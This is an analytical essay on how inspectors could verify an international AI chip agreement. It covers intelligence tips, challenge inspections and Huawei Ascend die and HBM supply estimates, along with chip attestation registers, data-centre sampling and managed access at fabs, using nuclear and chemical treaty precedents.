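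Baker examines the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The agency's normal procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

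Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon using secret facilities, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to sign. It requires those that sign to declare more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take samples at any other location in the country, with some restrictions.

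The Protocol has had few real tests. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret nuclear fuel plant while it was in force. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors used the Protocol to sample three suspected sites and found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. Ordinary checks can be slow. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the Protocol had undeclared material or activities.

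Purchase records have sometimes exposed a false explanation. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Inspectors could question a fab in the same way if it bought immersion resist for a building that supposedly had no immersion scanner.

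An AI chip agreement would probably depend on intelligence tips too, but most of them might come from the host state's main rival. Intelligence agencies would have to decide whether sharing a tip was worth the risk of exposing a source, and the host state might dismiss the tip as an excuse to look around a competitor's fab. Whistleblowers would help, and an agreement could protect them, but an engineer who reported a secret state project would still be taking a serious risk.

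### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets inspectors visit an undeclared site at short notice to settle a suspicion. The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

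The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, would make inspections harder to start, requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its council to approve each one. An agreement between two rivals would have no neutral members to vote on inspections. It could instead give each side a fixed number of challenges a year. The American–Russian missile treaties set annual quotas of 10 to 28 for visits to declared sites. A quota would discourage speculative inspections, because a side that used up its challenges on them would have none left for a serious tip.

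Inspectors looking for undeclared chip production would have to find the machines themselves. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface at a suspect site and look for uranium particles, but a fab leaves no comparable trace of what it has printed. Dust from a 7-nanometre line would be much the same as dust from a 28-nanometre line.

Scanners are hard to hide at short notice. Moving one means draining it, taking it apart, lifting out modules that weigh tonnes and later realigning everything, which takes much longer than a day. With 24 hours' warning, a state could remove the wafers and masks and wipe the logs, but the scanner would probably still be there. If the agreement required states to declare every immersion scanner, finding an undeclared one would prove a violation regardless of what it had printed. Without that rule, the state could claim it had used the scanner to make car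 chips.

The host state might refuse inspectors access. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that says it cannot give access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, such as a visit to an adjacent site. The IAEA can report a state whose compliance it cannot verify, even without proof of a weapons programme, though Baker notes that it usually waits for clear evidence. An AI agreement should set a deadline after which a refusal counts as a violation, because otherwise the state could keep talking until it had moved the scanner.

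### The dies that came from TSMC

TSMC made the largest known supply of undeclared Ascend dies in Taiwan, so a search of Chinese territory for fabs or scanners would not have found it. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, although export controls barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

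A teardown can identify who made a die but not how many others there are. SemiAnalysis later estimated that there were more than 2.9 million. The fab in the earlier example, which processes 20,000 wafers a month, would take six months to make that many working dies. SemiAnalysis blames poor customer screening, and believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies.

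Even a perfect count at SMIC would have missed these dies, so inspectors would need foreign chipmakers' cooperation to catch a similar purchase. TSMC holds the layout of everything it prints, so it could compare each large new design with known AI dies before production, whatever name was on the order. When inspectors took apart sample chips from data centres, they could also check where the dies were made. SMIC and TSMC use different standard cells, so a laboratory could easily recognise a TSMC die in a chip declared as SMIC's.

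### Opening the account

A material balance starts with the opening stock, and a state that understated that stock would have a secret supply from the first day. North Korea tried this with plutonium. After it accepted safeguards, the IAEA's first inspections found that it had processed more than it had declared.

For AI chips, the opening inventory would have to cover finished chips, loose dies, partly processed wafers, usable masks and scanners. The state should declare who made each die and when. Inspectors would count the stock, seal whatever the state did not need immediately, and compare the total with foreign suppliers' records.

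SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei show how wide the gaps could be. It estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Together, those chips would contain roughly 2 million to 2.2 million dies. If every die came from TSMC and a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million to 2.8 million dies, leaving between 130,000 and 440,000 in stock at the end of 2025. Each SMIC die used in those chips would leave one more TSMC die in stock.

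SemiAnalysis expected the stock of dies to run out by about June 2026, and Huawei may have used it all. But outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei still has 130,000 dies, which would be enough for some 50,000 two-die chips. Inspectors could estimate the remaining stock much more precisely with Huawei's packaging logs and TSMC's shipping records.

Those records will be more convincing if nobody can change them later. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that TSMC has a record of every AI chip it has made and should publish a hash of that record now. If TSMC opened the record years later, inspectors could check it against the hash and see what TSMC had sold to a company like Sophgo. The host state would have to show where those dies went.

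A state could still keep some back by falsely reporting that they had failed or gone into chips that no longer exist. To use them in AI chips later, it would also need high-bandwidth memory.

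## Do memory supply and chips in use confirm the count?

A declared total is more believable when it agrees with counts other people made elsewhere. If a packaging plant declares 200,000 finished chips, its suppliers should have sold it roughly enough memory for that many, and its customers should be able to show the chips to inspectors. A host state can falsify one plant's books fairly easily, but it is much harder to make them agree with the sales records of a memory maker in South Korea.

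### How memory limits the number of chips

HBM reaches the packaging plant in finished stacks, which inspectors can count. The largest number of chips that a supply of stacks allows is:

chips = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

The packaging yield matters because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes, a package that fails takes its memory with it.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if none failed, or 1.3 million at an 80 percent packaging yield. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in December 2024, after the United States announced export controls but before they took full effect.

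SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. It thought these would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips, although at eight stacks per chip, 2 million would be enough for only 250,000.

This limit is much tighter than any based on logic dies. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die that China's advanced fabs could produce. A state that hid working dies by underreporting its yield would gain little if it had no memory to package with them.

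However, the limit depends on the chip's design. The newer Ascend 950DT takes four stacks, so a million stacks would supply 125,000 910Cs or 250,000 950DTs before packaging losses. A state might also use chips with a stack missing. Epoch AI calculates that a 950DT with one faulty stack would have 108 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, and three quarters of the bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory). Inspectors should therefore base the limit on the fewest stacks a chip needs to run.

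They also have to match the right months. Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, and it assumes that CXMT reaches the HBM capacity in published forecasts only at the end of each year. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by three quarters.

### China's own memory

CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis forecasts of 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

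Many of the resulting chips may not work at first. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, even though as little as 20 percent of its output was usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at the South Korean maker SK Hynix. CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

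*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) said in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC, would supply the memory for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. At four stacks each and an 80 percent packaging yield, those chips would need 1.2 million stacks. Either the estimate is too high or Huawei has a supplier that outsiders haven't identified. Inspectors could find out by opening a few chips, because the layout of the memory dies should show who made them.

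Foreign sales records will become less useful as China makes more of its own HBM. The host state could direct CXMT as easily as SMIC, so inspectors would need their own counts at the memory plants. They would face the same problem with yield there as at the logic fab. If CXMT's true yield were 30 percent and it reported 20 percent, its books would omit a third of its working memory.

Inspectors should count HBM stacks at the plants that finish them, which may not be CXMT's. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies. Epoch AI expects two more companies, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

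Chip designers other than Huawei will buy some of this memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others make more chips. A count at the memory plants would therefore give an upper limit on the number of AI chips with HBM in the whole country, and inspectors would need delivery records to divide that number among the designers.

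### Chips that escape the memory count

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the chips' memory comes from. The last column gives the number of memory stacks, counting eight for each 910C and four for each 950DT.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | HBM stacks in the finished chips |
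|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | None |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, which lasted longer because of smuggling in 2025 | 3.4 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 960,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 320,000 |

A count of HBM would miss half of these chips. SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That may be right for chips that use HBM, which Epoch AI estimates at 750,000, but the 950PR brings the total well above 1 million.

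The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage at which a language model processes its input before it starts to answer. SemiAnalysis considers such memory unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, or for serving models on a large scale. A secret data centre full of 950PRs would therefore be less useful to a state than one full of 950DTs, but the state could still do a lot of computing there.

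Counting ordinary memory would hardly help. Baker's minimum for a serious violation involves 10,000 chips. Each 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, so that many would use as much as about 107,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Inspectors would not notice that quantity missing from the supply of China's phone makers. Epoch AI thinks it possible that CXMT designed a special memory module for Huawei. If it did, inspectors could count those modules as they count HBM stacks.

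Old stock also weakens the limit. SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had a useful amount. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts about 7.6 million for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for the fifth of packages that fail. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

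This result depends heavily on the assumed share. If Huawei had received 90 percent of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for 410,000 chips. If it had received 70 percent, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000. Inspectors could replace the guess with a count of the stacks still in Huawei's warehouses, and check that count against Samsung's shipping records and Huawei's packaging logs.

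Smuggled memory is harder to trace. SemiAnalysis says two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips, from which a buyer could presumably remove it. It believes this trade stopped after it drew attention to the companies, but that other routes may exist. Epoch AI, which describes the smuggling as alleged, estimates how much memory was smuggled from how far the two distributors' revenue rose above its usual level, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

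At that price, the memory for 10,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each would cost about $14 million. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would have to smuggle more than $40 billion worth of HBM in 2028 to reach even 11 percent of NVIDIA's output. Smuggling that much is implausible, but a secret data centre needs only a tiny fraction of that amount.

A state could also try to recover stacks from failed packages or from old AI chips. In the earlier hypothetical month, 48,000 packages failed the final test. If workers could remove a tenth of the stacks from these packages undamaged, they could supply 4,800 new packages. Inspectors should therefore watch the plant crush each failed package with its memory still attached.

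### Matching chips in use to the register

Chips already in use provide another check on the declared total. If every chip passes through the joint key station, the two sides share a register with one entry for each. Once a month, say, the inspectors' server could request an attestation from each chip and check it against the chip's certificate. By comparing the replies with the register, inspectors could sort the chips into four groups:

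- **Reporting.** The chip has sent a valid reply, and its firmware is an approved version.
- **Declared idle.** The owner says the chip is in a warehouse, in transit or held as a spare.
- **Declared destroyed.** Inspectors have a record of its destruction, and the register has cancelled its certificate.
- **Unexplained.** The chip has never reported, or has stopped reporting, and the owner has given no reason.

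Many chips can be idle for innocent reasons. Epoch AI counts around 700,000 H200s that NVIDIA had in stock at the end of 2025, and another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that NVIDIA wrote off after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. A count of reporting chips would have missed all of them. Inspectors would need to visit the warehouses, pick serial numbers at random, and watch as those chips are switched on and respond.

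Chip destruction needs a witness, because a state could report a chip as scrap and keep using it. Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction and leave cameras running at the plant. Alternatively, an agreement could require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility.

An agreement would also need a deadline for owners to explain why a chip has stopped reporting. If a chip missed two monthly reports, for example, its owner might have a week to produce the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could log when they are switched on and off, and that inspectors could ask about the gaps. If an owner said a chip had been in storage but its log showed three months of continuous work, that would be strong evidence of a violation, provided inspectors could trust the chip to keep an accurate log.

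Valid replies show that registered chips exist, but they can't rule out unregistered ones. If 184,000 chips reply, there must be working hardware holding 184,000 different device keys. If the state also had 10,000 unregistered chips in a secret data centre, inspectors would not know where to send queries to them, and the operator would have no reason to let them reply. The inspectors' server would receive the same 184,000 replies with or without the secret data centre. A second chip with a copied key would be just as hard to notice, because only the original would need to reply.

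Replies are also weak evidence of where a chip is, because a state could move a registered chip to a secret site and relay its replies over a network. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring chips to verify their approximate location, but SemiAnalysis thinks location tracking is technically intractable and easy to bypass.

Chips made before the agreement may be unable to report at all. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. They expect the census to cover nearly all of them fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in large data centres. But they acknowledge that a government could press companies to falsify their records, and that it would be very difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists.

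### Checking data centres in person

Inspectors can check whether registered chips are where their owners say by choosing identifiers at random from a data centre's list and asking to see those chips. Suppose owners declared 200,000 chips but had moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. By the sampling formula used for finished chips, 45 random requests would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If owners declared 2.3 million chips, the number made in a year by the larger fab in the earlier example, and the same 10,000 were missing, inspectors would need about 530 requests for the same chance.

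Baker did the same calculation for a far larger world stock of 2.5 billion chips and found that inspectors would have to examine up to 580,000 of them a year. Even so, Baker concluded that, relative to the world economy, inspections would probably cost less than ten times as much as nuclear inspections do.

Owners could most easily explain a missing chip by saying they had just shipped it. Baker therefore suggests that data centres and warehouses keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. If that period were 30 days and owners had to report each arrival at once, inspectors would know that every chip reported in the past 30 days had to be there.

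Asking an operator to show the listed chips will not reveal extra ones, so inspectors also have to count the chips in the room. An operator could install unregistered chips among registered ones, put them in an area declared as offices, build a hidden room, or move them around the building ahead of the inspectors. Baker proposes comparing the building with its declared plans, posting someone at the exits, counting the chips in the server rooms and reading the identifiers of some of them.

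Huawei tends to build systems in fixed sizes, which should make this easier. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. If inspectors found 26 of these systems, the register should list 9,984 chips. If it listed only 9,600, an entire system would be missing.

None of this works at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Such a site would not need many machines, since 10,000 chips are only slightly more than the 8,192 in one of Huawei's planned SuperPoDs. To find it, inspectors would depend on satellite images, purchases of data-centre equipment, intelligence tips and challenge inspections, much as they would when looking for a secret fab.

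### One year's accounts side by side

The counts are most useful together, because a gap in one can have many causes and the others rule some of them out. The table below uses invented figures for a year in which a state makes chips with two logic dies and four HBM stacks each. Output is smaller than in the earlier example, whose 2.9 million packages would have needed 11.5 million stacks even at four each. For simplicity, the declared stocks of dies and memory are the same at the start and end of the year. The memory comes from a foreign maker that keeps its own sales records.

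| Count | Declared by the host state | Found by inspectors or the supplier | Explanation for the extra stacks that it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working logic dies | 500,000 | 500,000 | The plant used them in extra packages with dies from the declared fab |
| Packages assembled | 250,000, of which 200,000 work | 250,000, of which 200,000 work | More packages failed than the plant declared |
| Memory stacks | 1,000,000 | 1,060,000 | This is the discrepancy |
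| Device keys issued | 200,000 | 200,000 | The key station registered the extra chips |
| Registered chips | 184,000 reporting, 12,000 idle, 4,000 destroyed | 184,000 reporting, 12,000 idle, 4,000 destroyed | Extra chips are reporting with the keys of idle or destroyed ones |

The supplier sold 60,000 more memory stacks than the packaging plant says it used. The die count makes it unlikely that the plant built extra packages from the fab's own output, because inspectors saw every working die go into a declared package and watched the fab crush the rest. The declared packages don't explain the gap either, because inspectors counted the failed ones before they were crushed, and X-rays of a sample showed four stacks in each.

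The gap could still have an innocent explanation. Stacks on their way to the plant on 31 December would appear in the supplier's sales but not in the plant's records. The supplier sells about 20,000 stacks a week, so the gap equals nearly three weeks of deliveries. Stacks in transit at the end of the previous December arrived during the year, so only an increase in the number in transit would help explain the gap. The plant might also have dropped or damaged some stacks before assembly, in which case it should have the pieces.

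Inspectors would ask the supplier for the serial numbers of the 60,000 stacks and ask the host state to show the stacks. If the state couldn't, the most worrying explanation would be a second packaging plant using logic dies from a hidden fab or an undeclared stockpile. With 30,000 such dies, the missing memory would be enough for 15,000 packages. At the same packaging yield, about 12,000 would work, which is more than Baker's minimum for a serious violation.

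The discrepancy is only 6 percent of the declared memory, so outsiders would probably miss it. Their estimates of TSMC's wafer output already differ by similar amounts. Inspectors could detect it only with the supplier's delivery records and their own count at the packaging plant.

Inspectors would see no gap if the state had bought the 60,000 stacks from a smuggler, because the supplier's sales to China would come to exactly 1,000,000 and every row would agree. They would also see no gap if the secret chips used phone-type memory, as the 950PR probably does. In either case, they would have to find the undeclared dies, the second packaging plant or the data centre where the chips were running.

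## Can a fab be inspected without giving away its process secrets?

Several of the checks on wafers, masks and scanners would put inspectors or their cameras inside a working fab, where much of what they could see is a trade secret. The host state would want to limit what inspectors learn, but they need some of the facts it would most like to hide.

### What a fab wants to hide

A process recipe sets the gases, temperature, pressure and time for one step on one machine. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps, and engineers find the right recipes through trial and error that ruins many wafers. A rival who obtained the recipes could skip much of that work. Scanner settings, such as the focus and the dose of light, are sensitive for the same reason.

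The masks and wafers also carry customers' designs. Huawei would not want its layouts to leak, and the fab's other customers would not want inspectors studying chips unrelated to AI.

A fab's yield reveals its costs. If a customer learned that SMIC's yield had risen from 20 to 30 percent, it would ask for a lower price. American officials would be interested too, because a low yield suggests that export controls are working and a high one might prompt them to add more.

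SMIC has a further reason to hide its machines. Foreign export controls restrict what it may buy, and SemiAnalysis has described how restricted equipment could reach China through third countries. A list of SMIC's machines with their serial numbers could show which ones arrived that way and who sold them. The United States could then use the list as evidence for new sanctions.

Inspectors could do without most of the recipe settings, but they need the implant doses because a changed dose could weaken a security circuit even if the masks stay the same. They also need the yield to convert a count of wafers into a count of chips, and the list of scanners to rule out undeclared production.

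A fab probably cannot keep its yield entirely secret from inspectors. In the earlier hypothetical month, 20,000 wafers with 80 dies each became 192,000 two-die chips. Anyone with those figures can calculate that 24 percent of the dies ended up in working chips. The host state has to declare the number of chips, inspectors at the gate would see the wafers leave, and anyone who opens a chip can measure its dies. A more realistic aim is to limit knowledge of the yield to a few inspectors and keep it from SMIC's competitors.

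### Managed access at chemical sites

Inspectors in other fields have long worked under managed access, agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's section on challenge inspections sets detailed rules for this. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces that section in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

Inspectors may photograph and log vehicles leaving the site and take air, soil and wipe samples around its edge. They also have a right to go inside, but must negotiate how much they see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals and their breakdown products. It may also limit the number of buildings inspectors enter, while letting them choose which ones.

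In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

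These rules would need changes before they could work at a fab. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to admit it to the site. In those five days, a fab could remove undeclared wafers and masks. The deadlines for declared sites are shorter. The convention also exempts people and their private cars from inspection as they leave, which would be a serious gap at a fab because a wafer fits in a rucksack. Since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real dispute.

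### Short-notice access to centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment plants are a closer match for fabs. Their centrifuges are commercial secrets that can also be used to make material for nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors visit repeatedly. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, trace the access rules to talks held between 1980 and 1983 among the countries that owned the technology, the IAEA and Europe's nuclear inspectorate. Operators agreed to open their centrifuge halls within two hours of a request.

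Inspectors typically make 4 to 14 such visits a year, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). They look for changes in the pipes that connect the centrifuges, because an operator could rearrange those pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. They can also measure the gas's enrichment through the pipe wall and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. They do not need to see the centrifuges' rotors or bearings.

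Operators of enrichment plants seldom allow inspectors to take gas samples in the hall, but offer other sampling points. To spot changes, inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the state and the IAEA. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* recommends fixed walking routes that keep secret equipment out of view but let inspectors see the necessary pipes. It accepts curtains and covers only where restricting access would not protect the secret adequately.

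Inspectors can detect changes during brief visits. In an unannounced inspection of Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, they found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*.

However, the negotiators of the 1980s designed the visits to detect highly enriched uranium and did not address the use of undeclared feed to make extra low-enriched uranium. Boyer and colleagues write that the IAEA did not seriously take up timely detection of this practice until 2005. In their example, a plant that understated its capacity by 20 percent would need 19 days to make a significant quantity. Inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for an even chance of arriving during those 19 days.

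Negotiators at a fab could make a similar mistake if they agreed on covers and routes with only the governance features in mind. They might hide the machines that inspectors must watch to count chips.

### A fab, room by room

No treaty has set managed access rules for a fab. The table adapts the chemical and nuclear rules to the rooms that matter most.

| Room | What inspectors would check | What the fab could hide | What it would offer instead |
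|---|---|---|---|
| Mask store | The tag, seal and edge flaws of each mask | The pattern | A machine comparison that reports only mismatches |
| Lithography bay | The number of scanners, and the masks and wafers entering each one | Screens and settings | Cameras that see only the loading points; sealed exposure counters |
| Wafer test | Wafer numbers and a sample of retested dies | Speeds, voltages and the customer's test data | A pass or fail for each die |
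| Packaging | The number of dies, memory stacks and packages | Assembly settings and detailed X-ray images | Software that counts the parts in each X-ray and deletes the image |
| Data systems | The position of each wafer and the mask used on it | Recipes and engineers' notes | A daily file with only the agreed entries |

The mask patterns are sensitive because they show both Huawei's circuits and the optical corrections SMIC has developed for its own scanners. But inspectors need to see part of the design to review the security module and its connections. A small team could read the module's design in a room at the site, with the files kept under both sides' seals between visits. Software could search the rest of the chip for routes around the module and show the reviewers only the suspicious routes.

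At wafer test, the fab could hide how fast each die runs, but inspectors who watch the failed dies being crushed would learn how many failed. Packaging should cause fewer arguments, though the host state might object to X-ray images that could reveal a design, as the Soviets did at Votkinsk.

Inspectors would have little reason to watch the machines that etch wafers or deposit layers on them. The IAEA notes that a state may draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step. At a fab, cameras could read the identification number of each wafer entering or leaving the etching area, so nobody would need to look at the machines inside.

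But a fab could hide an undeclared scanner in a closed area. Inspectors could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that lets them choose a certain number of buildings to enter. Suppose a fab had 40 closed areas and let inspectors look into any four on each monthly visit. If they chose at random each time, they would have a 72 percent chance of finding a scanner hidden in one of them within a year. Scanners are too heavy to move easily between visits.

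Clean-room rules limit both what inspectors can do and how the fab can hide its equipment. Everyone wears a full suit, and ordinary paper, cardboard and cloth are forbidden because they shed particles. The fab would have to use plastic film or rigid panels instead of curtains, without blocking the clean air flowing down from the ceiling. Inspectors could not use a camera flash or a white torch in the lithography bay, which is lit yellow because blue and ultraviolet light would expose the resist. Handling a bare wafer would probably ruin it.

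A host state could use these rules as an excuse to keep inspectors out. To prevent this, the two sides could approve the inspectors' suits and cameras in advance and store them at the fab under both sides' seals. Inspectors could also do some of the work from outside the clean room. Many fabs have windows along a corridor, and the floor below usually holds pumps, pipes and power cables. Inspectors could follow the cables and cooling pipes to check how many large machines were connected above, without seeing their settings.

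The two sides would still argue about particular covers. Each American–Russian arms treaty set up a commission to handle disputes over how to carry it out. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, find that these commissions settled many technical issues, but that success in serious disputes often depended more on politics than on technical questions.

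### Instruments that give only a yes or no

An instrument can protect some secrets by reporting only whether a rule has been met. Nuclear inspectors have one such device, a monitor fixed to a pipe at an enrichment plant to detect highly enriched uranium. In 2009 Durst and colleagues wrote that its use in the field had been limited, but they expected inspectors to install more "Go/No Go" monitors.

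An equivalent for implant doses could measure the electric current that the dopant beam delivers to each wafer, compare the total with a dose the designer had committed to earlier, and show a green or red light. The mask comparison and the X-ray counter in the table would work similarly. Chip factories already use machines that make the underlying measurements, but the treaty versions are only proposals.

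The host state might suspect that the instrument secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors might suspect that someone has rigged it to show green every time. The two sides could build several identical copies, each take some apart, and install one of the rest. Inspectors would then need to test the installed copy with a few wafers that had deliberately wrong doses.

The two sides should also agree on the questions in advance. If inspectors could ask whether the yield was above 30 percent, then above 35, and so on, they could work out the yield from the answers. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can narrow a number down to one of 1,024 equal ranges.

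### Records committed in advance

Nuclear inspectors also use "mailbox" declarations, in which a plant enters its records in a secure computer every day and cannot take them back. Inspectors visit at random times, open the mailbox, and compare that day's entries with what they find. Some nuclear fuel factories had used mailboxes for two decades by 2006, according to Boyer and colleagues.

A fab could do the same without handing over its whole log. Every day it would commit to its wafer records by hash, as the designer would to the tiles of a layout, and it would later open only the records of wafers the inspectors chose. The hashes need the secret random numbers because the entries in a wafer record are fairly predictable, and without those numbers someone could guess the contents and check each guess against the hash.

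The hash would prove that nobody had changed the record, but not that the record was originally true, so inspectors would also have to compare a random sample of the wafers with their records. The fab would therefore have to keep its finished wafers long enough for inspectors to check them.

Boyer and colleagues calculated that inspectors could visit an enrichment plant 6 times a year if it held its cylinders for 32 days, or 18 times if it held them for 11. They favoured 10 to 14 visits. If a fab making 20,000 wafers a month held finished wafers for 14 days, about 9,200 would be waiting at any time, in 370 carriers. The hold would add two weeks to production, which already takes about eight months, so the fab would probably prefer resident inspectors who could check wafers as they left.

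### A computer both sides trust

Some comparisons require confidential data from both sides. For example, a supplier might not want to reveal all its sales, nor a fab all its purchases. A computer that neither could secretly alter might compare the two lists and print only the discrepancies.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a much larger version, a data centre verified by both sides that analyses secret data without revealing it. They think serious efforts could make this kind of verification possible within a few years. Baker and colleagues say that small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built. Both proposals are meant to check how states use AI chips.

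Checking a fab's accounts would take far less computing. A month's test results for 1.6 million dies would fit on an ordinary laptop, so the two sides could buy several laptops at random, dismantle some, and keep one offline in a sealed room. That laptop could confirm that the number of dies tested equalled the total packaged, stored and crushed. If the host state typed in false numbers, the laptop might confirm a false account, so it would need figures directly from the inspectors' cameras.

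### The tool list and sanctions

SMIC once took part in the United States' "validated end-user" programme, which let approved Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, American officials could review the companies on site. The Federal Register (2007) reported that the five companies in one announcement had received about $54 million of eligible goods in 2006, or 18 percent of all licensed exports to China.

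The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, listed the SMIC facilities covered by its validated end-user programme. It removed SMIC from the programme in December 2016 at the company's request (BIS, *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*, 2016). In August 2025 the agency announced that it would withdraw validated end-user status from three companies in China, including Samsung's subsidiary (BIS, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*).

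The programme suggests that a Chinese fab might accept some outside scrutiny in exchange for equipment. But it also gives SMIC reason to doubt that the United States would keep such a bargain. SMIC could hand over its tool list under an AI chip agreement and then see its suppliers sanctioned.

The United States could promise not to use inspection data to enforce its export controls. That promise would be hard to police, because an official who had seen the data could look for the same facts elsewhere and claim to have found them independently.

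An amnesty would be clearer. The host state would declare every scanner by a certain date, and the inspecting state would agree not to punish anyone for how those machines had reached China. But an amnesty would forgive smuggling and might encourage a rush of purchases before the deadline, which American politicians might find hard to accept. Without a promise like this, though, the host state would have a strong reason to leave its most legally risky machines off the list.

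A trusted computer could hide part of the list by matching SMIC's serial numbers with ASML's worldwide sales and reporting only the scanners that nobody had declared. But if a buyer in a third country could not produce a scanner it had bought, and the computer did not report that scanner as undeclared, investigators would conclude that it was in China. The computer could therefore hide which fab had the scanner, but could not reliably hide the smuggling.

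### Espionage and targeting

The people best able to recognise a violation could also learn the most from inspecting a fab. China, for example, would have good reason to worry if an American lithography engineer inspected SMIC one year and worked for Intel the next. An agreement could bar inspectors from working in the chip industry for several years after they stop inspecting, but they would still remember what they had seen.

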